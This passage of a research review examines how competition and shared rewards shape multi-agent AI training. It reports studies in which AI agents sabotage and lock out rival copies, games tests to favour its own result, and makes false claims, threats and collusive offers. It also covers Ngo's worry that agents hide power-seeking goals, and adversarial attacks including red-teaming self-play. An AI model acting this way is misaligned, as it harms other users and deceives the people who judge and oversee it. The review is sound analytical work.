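The gains were also much smaller for the last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length. This may be because self-play partly taught the less finished models to use abilities they already had, for example by working through a problem before answering. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides some support for this from proposer-solver training, a different method in which a model sets itself problems. Given many attempts per problem,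 the trained coding model did not go beyond what the original model could solve.

The best evidence that an equal rival matters is SPIRAL's comparison of self-play with training against fixed opponents, because it kept the games the same and changed only the opponent. Gains levelled off early against fixed language models, and performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Self-play gains also began to level off in extended runs.

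Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned habits in the games that are useful in mathematics. They used another model, GPT-4.1, to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. In those from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the games caused the habits to appear in mathematics.

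The study also does not separate the effect of competition from the effect of practice. Doing so would require a comparison group of models trained with the same amount of computation on single-player puzzles or cooperative games. Liu and colleagues mention cooperative games as future work.

### GameSmith: how much of the gain comes from self-play?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several of the missing controls in *GAMESMITH*. They used a language model to write 26 new two-player games and added the three from SPIRAL. To catch errors, they had a second model write its own version of each game from the description and rejected any game where the two versions gave different outcomes.

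The model first imitated games that Qwen3-32B, a larger model, had played against itself, including its written reasoning. It then improved by self-play. A separate group imitated Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems unrelated to games. The scores below are averages over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before training | After imitating non-game solutions | After imitating games | After imitating games, then self-play |
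|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17 points and self-play added 2.4. Across the four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Ordinary problems produced most of the same gain in three models and a larger gain in Mistral-Nemo, so the games were not essential. When the researchers removed the larger model's reasoning and left only its moves, all four models performed worse than before training, so the reasoning was evidently what made the game records useful.

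Even the small gains from self-play depended on the training method. With SPIRAL's way of averaging past results, self-play on the new games slightly lowered two models' scores. These runs typically reached their best score within the first 40 of 200 steps and then fell well below their starting point. Li and colleagues got better results with a method that shares information between similar games. The self-play scores also appear to come from the best saved version of each run, while the imitation scores come from the final version, so the comparison may favour self-play.

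Self-play also took more than thirty times as much GPU time per run as imitation, not counting the compute for the larger model. The twelve self-play runs took about 9,100 GPU hours, and the sixteen imitation runs took about 360.

Li and colleagues also ran self-play on SPIRAL's original three games after a stage of imitation, and the self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. This is consistent with SPIRAL's larger gain of about ten points, because SPIRAL started from models that had not done the imitation stage. The results suggest that self-play and imitation teach much of the same thing. But imitation requires a better model to imitate, and a developer with the strongest available model doesn't have one, so even a small gain from self-play could be valuable to that developer.

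### Cycles and blind spots

An equal opponent can keep an agent changing without making it better, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Such a cycle inflates ratings and wastes training, because the agent keeps solving the same problems. It can happen even in complicated games. Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that found such a cycle among versions of AlphaGo and Zen, an older Go program.

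Cycles are more likely when an agent forgets how to beat strategies from early in training, because those strategies can then become effective again. This is one reason to store past versions of the agent and keep playing against them. Some forgetting is harmless, though. AlphaZero often played certain chess openings for a while and later abandoned them, presumably because it had found better ones.

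Agents can also adapt too closely to their own style. Bansal and colleagues found that wrestlers trained for a long time against one opponent became good at beating that kind of opponent but not others. Training three wrestlers together, with each one's opponents drawn from the whole group, made the human-like wrestlers much better against opponents from outside the group but made little difference to the ant-like ones.

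An agent that always faces an equal opponent can become extremely strong and still have a weakness that its copies never exploit. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play, plays better than any human. In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. That program won most of its games against KataGo, although it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat. It won mainly by leading KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large ring of stones. KataGo had little practice with this situation because its copies had rarely created it during self-play.

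DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a more elaborate form of self-play to deal with both problems. DeepMind trained a *league* of agents. The main agents played against one another, against stored versions from throughout training, and against opponents called exploiters. Some exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, while others looked for strategies that worked against the whole league. The stored versions made it harder for a main agent to succeed by cycling, since it had to beat earlier strategies too. The exploiters found weaknesses that a main agent's own copies would have missed, and the main agents then trained against those exploiters.

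The league poses a problem for the proposal to let agents compete only with themselves. An exploiter is rewarded only for beating another agent, and it doesn't have to play well in general. DeepMind repaired the weaknesses of self-play by adding more rivalry. Developers do something similar when they train an attacker model against a defender model.

### Pressure that does not come from the reward rule

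So far, the reward has determined who competes with whom. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that in a rich environment, much of the pressure on agents will instead come from their interactions. He considers how autocurricula might produce artificial general intelligence (AI with broad cognitive skills) and predicts that the reward function will not directly encourage such a system's most interesting behaviour.

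In his example, several agents live in a simulated world and receive a reward for gathering food. To gather more, they might form coalitions, invent ways to communicate or learn how their world works, even though the designer never asked for any of this. Something similar happened on a small scale in hide-and-seek, where agents learned to use ramps and boxes although their reward depended only on who could see whom.

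In Ngo's example, the food reward is not a rival reward, because each agent's reward depends only on how much it gathers. The agents still compete if there isn't enough food for all of them. Rewarding each agent for gathering more than it did last time wouldn't change this, because food that one agent takes is unavailable to the others. A designer who replaces a rival reward with an own-record reward may therefore leave much of the rivalry in place.

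Ngo worries that agents will carry lasting motives out of such an environment. If gathering resources is useful in nearly every situation during training, an agent might adopt it as a goal. Ngo thinks brief later training for a job is less likely to remove that goal than to teach the agent to hide it until it has more power. He suggests putting human instructions into the simulated world, rewarding agents for following them, and often choosing instructions that conflict with what the agents already want.

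One commenter objected that agents might obey only because obedience helps them survive and gather resources, in which case their original goals would remain. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that introducing the instructions early enough would help. None of this is based on an experiment. Ngo was also describing agents that would gain most of their abilities through long interaction with one another, whereas the models in SPIRAL had learned from large amounts of text before they played any games.

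The reward also matters. If the seekers in hide-and-seek had been rewarded for leaving the hiders hidden, the hiders would have had no reason to build shelters and the seekers no reason to climb into them. The reward made the two teams opponents, while the environment limited how they could compete. A designer who wants to remove rivalry therefore has to examine both, including whether agents share scarce resources and whether they can block, take or destroy what another agent needs. Training each agent alone would prevent such conflicts, but it would also remove the other learners that supply new problems.

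## Harmful behaviour that rivalry teaches

Rivalry can teach agents to harm one another, but so can a shortage of something they all need, and some contests have made agents safer. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than premise 1 of the proposal, which is that agents learn to harm one another because rivalry rewards it.

### Who gets harmed

A competing agent can harm its rivals, the judge or outsiders. It can block a rival, destroy its work or attack it. It can deceive the judge, meaning whoever decides its reward, such as the buyers in a market or the voters in an election. Outsiders neither compete nor decide the result, but they can still suffer from it. For example, a factory that undercuts its competitors by dumping waste in a river harms the people who live downstream.

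| Target | Typical harm | What makes it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Sabotage, aggression | The agent gains when a rival loses, or both need the same scarce resource |
| Judge or audience | Deception, manipulation | The judge can't check what it is rewarding |
| Outsiders | Damage to people with no say in the result | No agent's reward counts the damage |

Sabotage requires a rival, but an agent working alone can still deceive a judge or harm outsiders. Removing the reward for beating rivals could therefore stop sabotage while leaving deception as well rewarded as before. One act can also harm several targets. For example, a bidder that invents a qualification deceives the client and takes a contract from an honest competitor.

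### Scarcity can reward harm without rival reward

In the worked example, an agent rewarded for its absolute score works if obstructing its partner would earn it 4, but obstructs if that would earn it 6. Scarcity can raise the payoff from obstructing from 4 to 6.

Suppose two agents gather food, and each can gather up to 7 units a day. An agent that spends time obstructing the other can gather at most 6, and the obstructed agent gets only 1. If 14 units are available, both agents can gather 7, so obstructing lowers an agent's score to 6. If only 10 are available, two working agents get 5 each, but an obstructor still gets 6 because its partner leaves more food behind. The reward rule stays the same, but obstruction raises an agent's score once the supply falls below 12 units.

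Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this in 2017 with a simple video game called Gathering. Two agents moved around a small grid and received one point for each apple they collected. Apples grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no points and took time away from collecting apples.

The agents learned to collect apples and mostly leave each other alone when apples grew back quickly, but they learned to fire at each other much more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger networks also became more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking up apples. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but the experiment is still useful because no agent was rewarded for doing better than another.

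This could also be called rivalry, since both agents want the same apples, but it comes from the environment and not from the reward rule, as in Ngo's food example. Supplying more apples would work, and sharing the reward might too.

Language models competing for a limited resource can also do harm without being hostile. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get their jobs accepted by a computer system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent's behaviour made some sense on its own, but together the agents made the system nearly useless.

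### Competing businesses run by language models

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm in a more realistic setting. It analyses 20 runs of a simulation in which several models, usually four, each ran a vending-machine business for a year. The businesses shared a location and customers, and each model's score was its own profit. The models could email one another, trade goods and send money. Their instructions told them to run the business profitably but neither encouraged nor prohibited deception.

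The researchers used a language model to classify the 2,583 emails and a program to check factual claims against the simulation's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude, and 12.6% of the emails did. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion, which is a harm of cooperation rather than rivalry.

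The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. This fits the idea that scarcity encourages harm, but the result is uncertain because the estimates fell to 1.36 and 1.31 when the researchers repeated the classification with two other language models, and either could have been due to chance. A recent misaligned email from the recipient to the sender was a stronger predictor, multiplying the odds by 1.65. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, although the researchers could measure it for only 196 emails.

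Li and colleagues also compared how 12 of the models performed among competitors and alone. Average profit was $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 without. This comparison covers only business results, so it can't show whether competitors made the models more deceptive.

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The main classifier had access to summaries of the models' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and it found no clear intention to deceive in any of them. The models were also careless. Only about a fifth of the 755 emails that made a claim the sender could have checked came immediately after a relevant check. However, the reasoning behind 69 emails that had looked harmless showed that the sender knew it was misleading the recipient. Summaries can leave out such reasoning, so there may have been more cases.

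Li and colleagues studied finished models and did not train them further on the results of the simulation. Their findings therefore concern how models behave in competition, not what they learn from it. The same limit applies to Anthropic's experiments.

### Sabotage between copies of the same model

Anthropic's clearest example of harm to rivals involved three copies of one Claude model working on a shared computer. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each of several models.

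Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents locked one another out of the computer, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their software as someone else's. In some runs one agent won by force, in some all but one gave up, and in some the agents agreed on a truce. During a truce, they often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

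The program could not end up in three languages, so each of these agents could complete its task only if the others failed, even though no one had offered a reward for another's failure. The experiment also suggests that agents don't spare an opponent just because it is a copy of themselves, which matters for any plan that relies on self-play to keep competition harmless.

Agents with the same incompatible goals ended their conflict differently depending on the model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. Anthropic suspects that the difference depends partly on whether a model consistently considers what the other agents are trying to do. General ability isn't enough, because the most capable models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

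In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter with a contest over which version of the program performed best. This was much better than sabotage, but it created a new opportunity to cheat. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, while reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their users' tasks, so two users did not get what they had asked for.

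### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* describes experiments with simulated audiences that provide evidence about what training teaches. The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tasks based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles.

The basic method had three steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story.
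2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, read the messages and chose the one they preferred.
3. The model learned to imitate the message that most of them chose, together with the reasoning it had written before that message.

A more elaborate version also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results of the basic method. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

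| Task and model | Gain | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% |

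Harm increased in five of the six cases, but most rates were low to begin with. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, or about five more misleading pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Qwen's pitches three times, its counts differed by about four. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is more convincing because the rate more than doubled.

The link between success and harm is also looser than the paper's title suggests. In sales, Qwen became slightly more misleading but hardly more persuasive, while Llama became much more persuasive and hardly more misleading. On social media, Llama became more popular while spreading *less* disinformation, and the version that learned from comments reduced it further, to 5.53%. So a model can learn to please an audience without learning to deceive it. (The widely quoted pairing of a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more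 disinformation also combines results from two different models. The gain is Llama's and the increase in disinformation is Qwen's.)

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of detailed personalities. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. The average change in election disinformation was about zero, so some of the harms depended on the audience.

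The gains in persuasion, at least, extended beyond the simulated audience. Human participants who compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

### Was the rival or the judge responsible?

El and Zou found that models learned to mislead people, and they attribute this to competition. But both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and neither could interfere with the other, just as one answer can't interfere with another in GRPO. If anything, each model was competing with itself.

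A more likely cause is that the audience could not check the facts. In one example, the product description for a watch case did not specify its material. The untrained model left the material out, while the model trained on comments wrote that the case was made of soft silicone. A simulated customer who sees only the pitch cannot tell that this detail is invented and may well prefer the more specific message. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented facts because they can draw on outside knowledge.

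Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. In the first, each simulated person would rate a single message, and the model would learn from messages that scored above its own previous average. If misrepresentation rose just as much, comparison with another message would not be the cause. In the second, the audience would also see the original product description. If misrepresentation then fell, it would be more important for the designer to inform the judges better than to remove the competition.

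The same problem affects *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which language models bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each of two bidders had a private description of its abilities, costs and timetable. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them using only their public statements. An auditor, also played by GPT-4o, compared those statements with the private descriptions. A bidder then reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions before bidding again.

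When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models made at least one false statement in 84–94% of sessions before they had revised anything, so competition cannot have taught them to deceive. After the revision, the range was 90–98%. The revision did, however, increase the share of turns that contained deception by 12 to 20 percentage points. The models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

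Ying and colleagues describe this process as evolution and conclude that deception is a stable strategy under competition. But each agent's network did not change, and each agent revised its instructions only once, which isn't enough to show whether a strategy is stable. The agents may also have won more often because they learned other things from the review, such as what the client cared about.

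Some agents received guidance to find honest strategies when revising their instructions, and they often won too. Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract with this guidance. But about 40% of these agents' turns still contained deception, and Gemini and Kimi-K2 made over five deceptive claims per session, compared with under four for agents without guidance. The paper defines this measure as a count of deceptive claims, although Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires.

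They also tried each strategy in nine new scenarios. Qwen3-Max won all nine after guidance to deceive and six after guidance to be honest. A difference of three contracts is weak evidence for their claim that deception transfers better to new situations. The study shows how profitable deception can be when the judge has to rely on a bidder's own description of itself. But it had no version in which an agent had to win over the client alone, so it does not show that the presence of a rival bidder mattered.

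### Harm to people outside the contest

El and Zou note that disinformation usually harms the public rather than the company or campaign that spreads it. If a false story wins a simulated vote, the training method takes account of the vote but not of the effect on everyone else. In the elections task, both models also used more populist language after training. In one example, a model praised the candidate as a defender of the constitution before training, and afterwards accused the "radical progressive left" of attacking it. The people such a message attacks may not be in the audience the model is trying to win over.

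A rival may make this worse, because a company that refuses to exaggerate can lose customers to one that does, which gives it a reason to start exaggerating too. Economists and AI researchers often call this a race to the bottom. It is a plausible account of markets, but El and Zou did not test it, since neither message in their training contests came from a competitor that had adapted to the other.

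Agents can harm outsiders even when they aren't competing with each other. In another experiment, Anthropic found that teams of agents with a common goal reached less ethical but more effective solutions than a single agent did.

### Contests that made agents safer

Premise 1 also has exceptions in the other direction, because agents don't always learn harmful behaviour from competition. What they learn depends on what they have to do to win.

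In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones to race around a 75-metre course. They used a league similar to AlphaStar's, in which agents raced against past versions of themselves and against agents trained by other methods. In 64,000 simulated races with four drones each, the league-trained drones had about half as many collisions as drones trained to fly alone, and their average lap was slightly slower, at 4.96 seconds compared with 4.93.

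League training also worked on real drones. In five one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the league-trained drone finished every time. Schaepper completed 53% of the race on average, although he had finished all ten of his solo trials. He was usually behind and took increasing risks to catch up. Geles and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure made Schaepper, but not the drone, more reckless.

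Competition didn't reward collisions here because a crash usually harms both drones, and rival reward encourages harm only if the victim loses more than the attacker. If obstruction gave both agents a score of 0 in the worked example, a reward based on the difference in scores would also be 0, which is no better than if both had worked. In a four-drone race, a crash between two drones is even less attractive because it leaves the other two to take the top places.

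However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry. The solo-trained drones could not see their opponents, and when four copies of the same drone raced, there was an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. They had no reason to harm one another, but they had never learned to share the course. The league-trained drones may have been safer simply because they had practised with others. Their reward also included an adjustable term for how close they flew to one another, so they did not learn caution from competition alone.

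The variety of opponents also mattered. Four drones that trained together learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by following different paths. But when copies of any one of these drones raced each other, they completed about 60% of the course on average. The league-trained drones completed about 90% of it when four copies raced, but 56% when eight did.

The solo-trained drones won the most races despite their crashes, because they were so fast when they survived. A designer who rewarded only first place might have selected these dangerous drones. The league-trained drones also learned to block opponents, so racing did teach them some obstruction, though not the kind that usually destroys both drones.

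Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used rivalry to make a language model safer on purpose. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make it harder for the defender to handle.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
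3. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender gains reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The attacker's reward from the game is the exact opposite.

The penalty for refusing harmless requests matters because a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless. An attack stops earning reward once the defender can handle it, so training rewards the attacker for continuing to find new weaknesses.

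Liu and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the game would produce a safe defender if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In that version, a refusal always scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less. If the defender gave a harmful answer to some request, the attacker could keep making that request and hold the defender's score below 0. The defender could do better by refusing, so this can't be an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the defender therefore responds to every request in a way that the judge rates as safe.

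Real training may never reach that point, but the defender was still more robust on several safety tests than one trained against fixed attacks, with an improvement of 65.5% on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests. The attacks were also 21.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

Rivalry taught harmful skills in this experiment, because the same network learned to write better attacks. It improved safety because the attacks went only to the defender, which could win only by handling them well. The judge is especially important because if it can't detect a certain kind of harmful answer, training won't discourage the defender from giving it, and that answer would still count as safe under the proof.

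## Shared reward: what it removes and what it weakens

Premise 2 of the proposal is that shared reward removes the incentive to harm other agents. This is true if the group loses more reward from the harm than the attacker gains, and if the designer shares enough of the reward. But sharing also makes each agent's reward depend on what its teammates did, so the agent gets less information about whether its own actions helped.

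### How much sharing is enough

A designer can share any fraction of the reward. If *t* is that fraction, a common formula is

new reward = (1 − *t*) × own reward + *t* × group average

When *t* is 0, each agent keeps its own reward. When *t* is 1, all agents receive the same amount.

In the scarcity version of the worked example, two working agents score 5 each, while an agent that obstructs a working partner scores 6 and leaves the partner with 1. The average after obstruction is 3.5, so the obstructor's new reward is 6(1 − *t*) + 3.5*t*, or 6 − 2.5*t*. The reward for working is still 5, so working is the better choice once *t* exceeds 0.4. The threshold is the same against a partner that obstructs if two obstructors score 2 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because obstructing then gives a reward of 2 and working gives 1 + 2.5*t*.

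Larger groups need more reward sharing to deter obstruction. Suppose one of *n* working agents can gain 1 by obstructing a teammate, who loses 4. The group's total falls by 3, so its average falls by 3/*n*. If *t* is the weight on the group average in each agent's reward, the obstructor's reward changes by (1 − *t*) − 3*t*/*n*. This is negative only if *t* is greater than *n*/(*n* + 3), which is 0.77 for ten agents and 0.97 for a hundred.

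Sharing can't fix a reward that depends only on beating the other agent. If each of two agents receives its own score minus the other's, the two rewards always add up to zero, so their average is also zero. The formula then shrinks the reward for obstruction but doesn't remove it until *t* = 1, when both agents always receive zero and learn nothing. To avoid this, the designer has to share the scores themselves instead of the differences between them.

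Even fully shared reward doesn't prevent every harm within the group. If an agent can gain 6 by reducing a teammate's reward by 4, doing so raises the group average, so training favours the harm.

### A direct comparison with language models

*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and individual reward in the same environment. Four copies of a small language model each received one private number. The copies could message one another, and none had an assigned role. The team succeeded if any copy submitted all four numbers in ascending order.

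Under shared reward, every agent received a reward when the team succeeded, with a small deduction for the amount of text the team generated. Under individual reward, an agent received a reward only if its own list was correct. After training, teams with shared reward solved 93% of new problems, compared with 13% for teams with individual reward. Teams that learned by imitating successful attempts solved 35%, so good examples alone did not explain the difference.

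The agents with individual reward had learned to withhold information. An agent's number helped only its teammates, so more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent anything. They would all have done better if everyone had shared. Shared reward removed this conflict of interest, as premise 2 predicts.

In another task, the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, which any of them could find alone. Shared and individual reward worked about equally well. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the agents having no conflicting interests. The agents had also begun this task by imitating teams that exchanged messages, which may have helped them keep doing so under individual reward.

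The study covers two tasks, small models and one training run per condition. A gap of 80 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it concerns agents that failed to help one another. It doesn't show whether shared reward also stops language models from attacking one another.

### Why agents learn more slowly from a shared reward

An agent in a team has to work out which of the team's results it caused. This *credit assignment* problem gets harder as the team grows.

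Suppose *n* agents contribute independently to a total, and each contribution varies by the same amount, with standard deviation σ. The total then has a standard deviation of √*n* × σ. The covariance between one agent's contribution and the total is σ², so their correlation is

σ² ÷ (σ × √*n* × σ) = 1/√*n*

The correlation is 0.5 for four agents and 0.1 for a hundred. To detect the effect of its own actions, an agent in the larger team would need roughly a hundred times as many attempts as it would if it received only its own score.

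Partial sharing preserves more of the signal, meaning the correlation between an agent's own contribution and its reward. The table uses the same example, in which an agent can gain 1 by making a teammate lose 4.

| Agents | Sharing needed to stop obstruction from paying | Signal at that level | Signal with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
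| 100 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Shared reward can therefore make obstruction unprofitable without impairing learning much in a small team, but not in a large one. These figures are only a guide, because real teammates' contributions are rarely independent and designers seldom know how much an agent could gain by causing harm.

OpenAI used partial sharing to train OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It called the shared fraction *team spirit*. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. A low value at first gave each agent clearer feedback while it learned basic skills such as fighting. OpenAI wanted a high value later because its real goal was for the whole team to win. (The agents shared reward only within their team, which was competing against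 another.)

Short experiments supported starting training with little reward sharing. No sharing worked best at the very beginning, but team spirit (the degree of sharing) of 0.3 or 0.5 soon worked better. OpenAI expected full sharing to be best later in training but did not test this. The experiments stopped at a skill rating of about 175, compared with 254 for the version that beat the champions. When OpenAI later trained a new team from scratch, it reached the original's skill with team spirit at only 0.8.

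The calculation above suggests why stopping at 0.8 could help. In a team of five, the signal falls from 0.99 when *t* is 0.3 to 0.75 when it is 0.8 and 0.45 when it is 1, so most of the loss comes between 0.8 and full sharing.

Sharing reward can also do more harm than good when agents don't need one another. *Megaverse* (2021), a set of tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps of training. This improved results in tower building. In every other task, it made no difference or made results worse, because agents could score well while ignoring one another.

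### Free-riding and difference rewards

An agent can collect a shared reward without contributing, which is called free-riding. If three agents solve a problem while a fourth does nothing, all four receive the reward, and training makes the fourth more likely to do nothing again. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this the "lazy agent problem" and says it arises because agents cannot determine how much they contributed.

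This differs from free-riding among people, who usually do it because work takes effort and they can enjoy the result anyway. Full sharing removes that motive whenever an agent's work would raise the group's reward, and therefore its own. The agent may still fail to learn that its work helps. It may even learn to stay out of the way if its clumsy early attempts interfere with a more skilled teammate.

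*TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one language model proposes an answer and another reviews it. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a correct answer but the proposer keeps it, the team succeeds and the reviewer receives a reward for bad advice. *TRACER* instead rewards the proposer for correct answers and the reviewer for correct judgements. This works when a designer can define each role in advance and check it separately, which is harder in a team that organises itself.

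A more general repair is a *difference reward*, which compares the group's result with what it would have been without the agent:

difference reward = group's total − group's total without this agent

If three agents each contribute 5 and a fourth contributes nothing, the total is 15 with or without the fourth agent, so its difference reward is 0. Each working agent's difference reward is 15 − 10 = 5. A shared average would give all four agents 3.75.

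The same formula discourages obstruction. In the scarcity example, an agent working alone gathers 7 units. If a second agent joins and works, the total is 10, so the second agent's difference reward is 3. If the second agent obstructs instead, the total is 7 and its difference reward is 0.

An agent's difference reward is the group's total reward minus the total the group would have received without that agent. The agent can't affect the amount subtracted, so an action raises its difference reward exactly when it raises the group's total. If the agents' contributions simply add up, the subtraction also removes everything the others contributed, so the signal returns to 1 regardless of team size.

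Difference rewards require knowing or estimating what would have happened without each agent, which can mean rerunning the task for every member of the team. They can also undervalue backups. If two agents both find the exit to a maze, removing either one doesn't change the team's result, so each receives zero. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, addresses this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Calculating it exactly requires the result for every possible subset of the team, or 1,024 results for ten agents.

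*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO, the training method that compares several answers to one problem, can make the extra run without the model unnecessary. If a model's teammates would solve a question 60% of the time without it, a successful attempt with the model has a difference reward of 0.4 and a failed one has −0.6. When half the attempts succeed, the mean is −0.1, and GRPO subtracts it to get +0.5 and −0.5. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same results once their mean of 0.5 is subtracted, because the 60% is the same for every attempt and cancels out.

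This result applies to one learning model whose teammates do not change during training. It also removes only the teammates' average performance. If they happen to do well in one attempt and badly in another, the model still gets credit or blame for their luck, so the loss of signal in large teams remains.

*COSAC* (2026) tests a method that gives each agent its own credit by estimating what it contributed to the team's result. In a test of only ten multiple-choice questions, the method did better than the other training methods under three different rewards. Its lead was largest when the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, which is where individual contributions should be hardest to identify.

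### Fairness and altruism

Some designers give agents preferences about how rewards are distributed. An agent with *inequity aversion* loses reward when the outcomes are unequal. For two agents, the rule is

new reward = own reward − *a* × (how far the agent is behind) − *b* × (how far it is ahead)

In the scarcity example, an agent that obstructs a working partner ends up five points ahead, so it receives 6 − 5*b*. It would receive 5 by working, which is more when *b* exceeds 0.2.

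The penalty for being behind can have the opposite effect. An agent that works while its partner obstructs receives 1 − 5*a*, but one that obstructs back receives 2, so raising *a* makes retaliation more attractive. Whenever the other agent is ahead, its losses raise this agent's reward, so the term with *a* is a form of rival reward.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) compares inequity aversion with three other rewards in two simple video games. In Cleanup, two agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing directly and takes time away from collecting apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too many destroy the supply.

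The researchers' own rule combined altruism with fairness. It weighted an agent's own expected future reward at 0.3 and its partner's at 0.7, then subtracted a penalty for inequality. The Cleanup results come from ten trials of a version in which cleaning failed half the time.

| Reward | Combined reward per step, Cleanup | Trials in which both agents cleaned | Combined reward per step, Harvest |
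|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Fully shared | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

Under fully shared reward, one agent cleaned and the other only collected apples in all ten Cleanup trials. Pairs in which both agents cleaned earned 72% more reward than pairs that divided the labour this way. In Harvest, agents with fully shared reward depleted the apples, even though a lasting supply would have earned both of them more reward. The reward no longer favoured free-riding or greed, but the agents still didn't learn the better behaviour. So Premise 2 can be true of the incentives even when training falls short of cooperation.

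It is unclear how much of the improvement came from fairness. Wei and colleagues chose their rule's settings by trying several values. Their rule also used expected future rewards, while the inequity-averse agents responded to past ones, and the Harvest comparison used a single random seed. More altruism was not always better. In Cleanup, giving almost all the weight to the partner's reward made the agents' outcomes and workloads much less equal.

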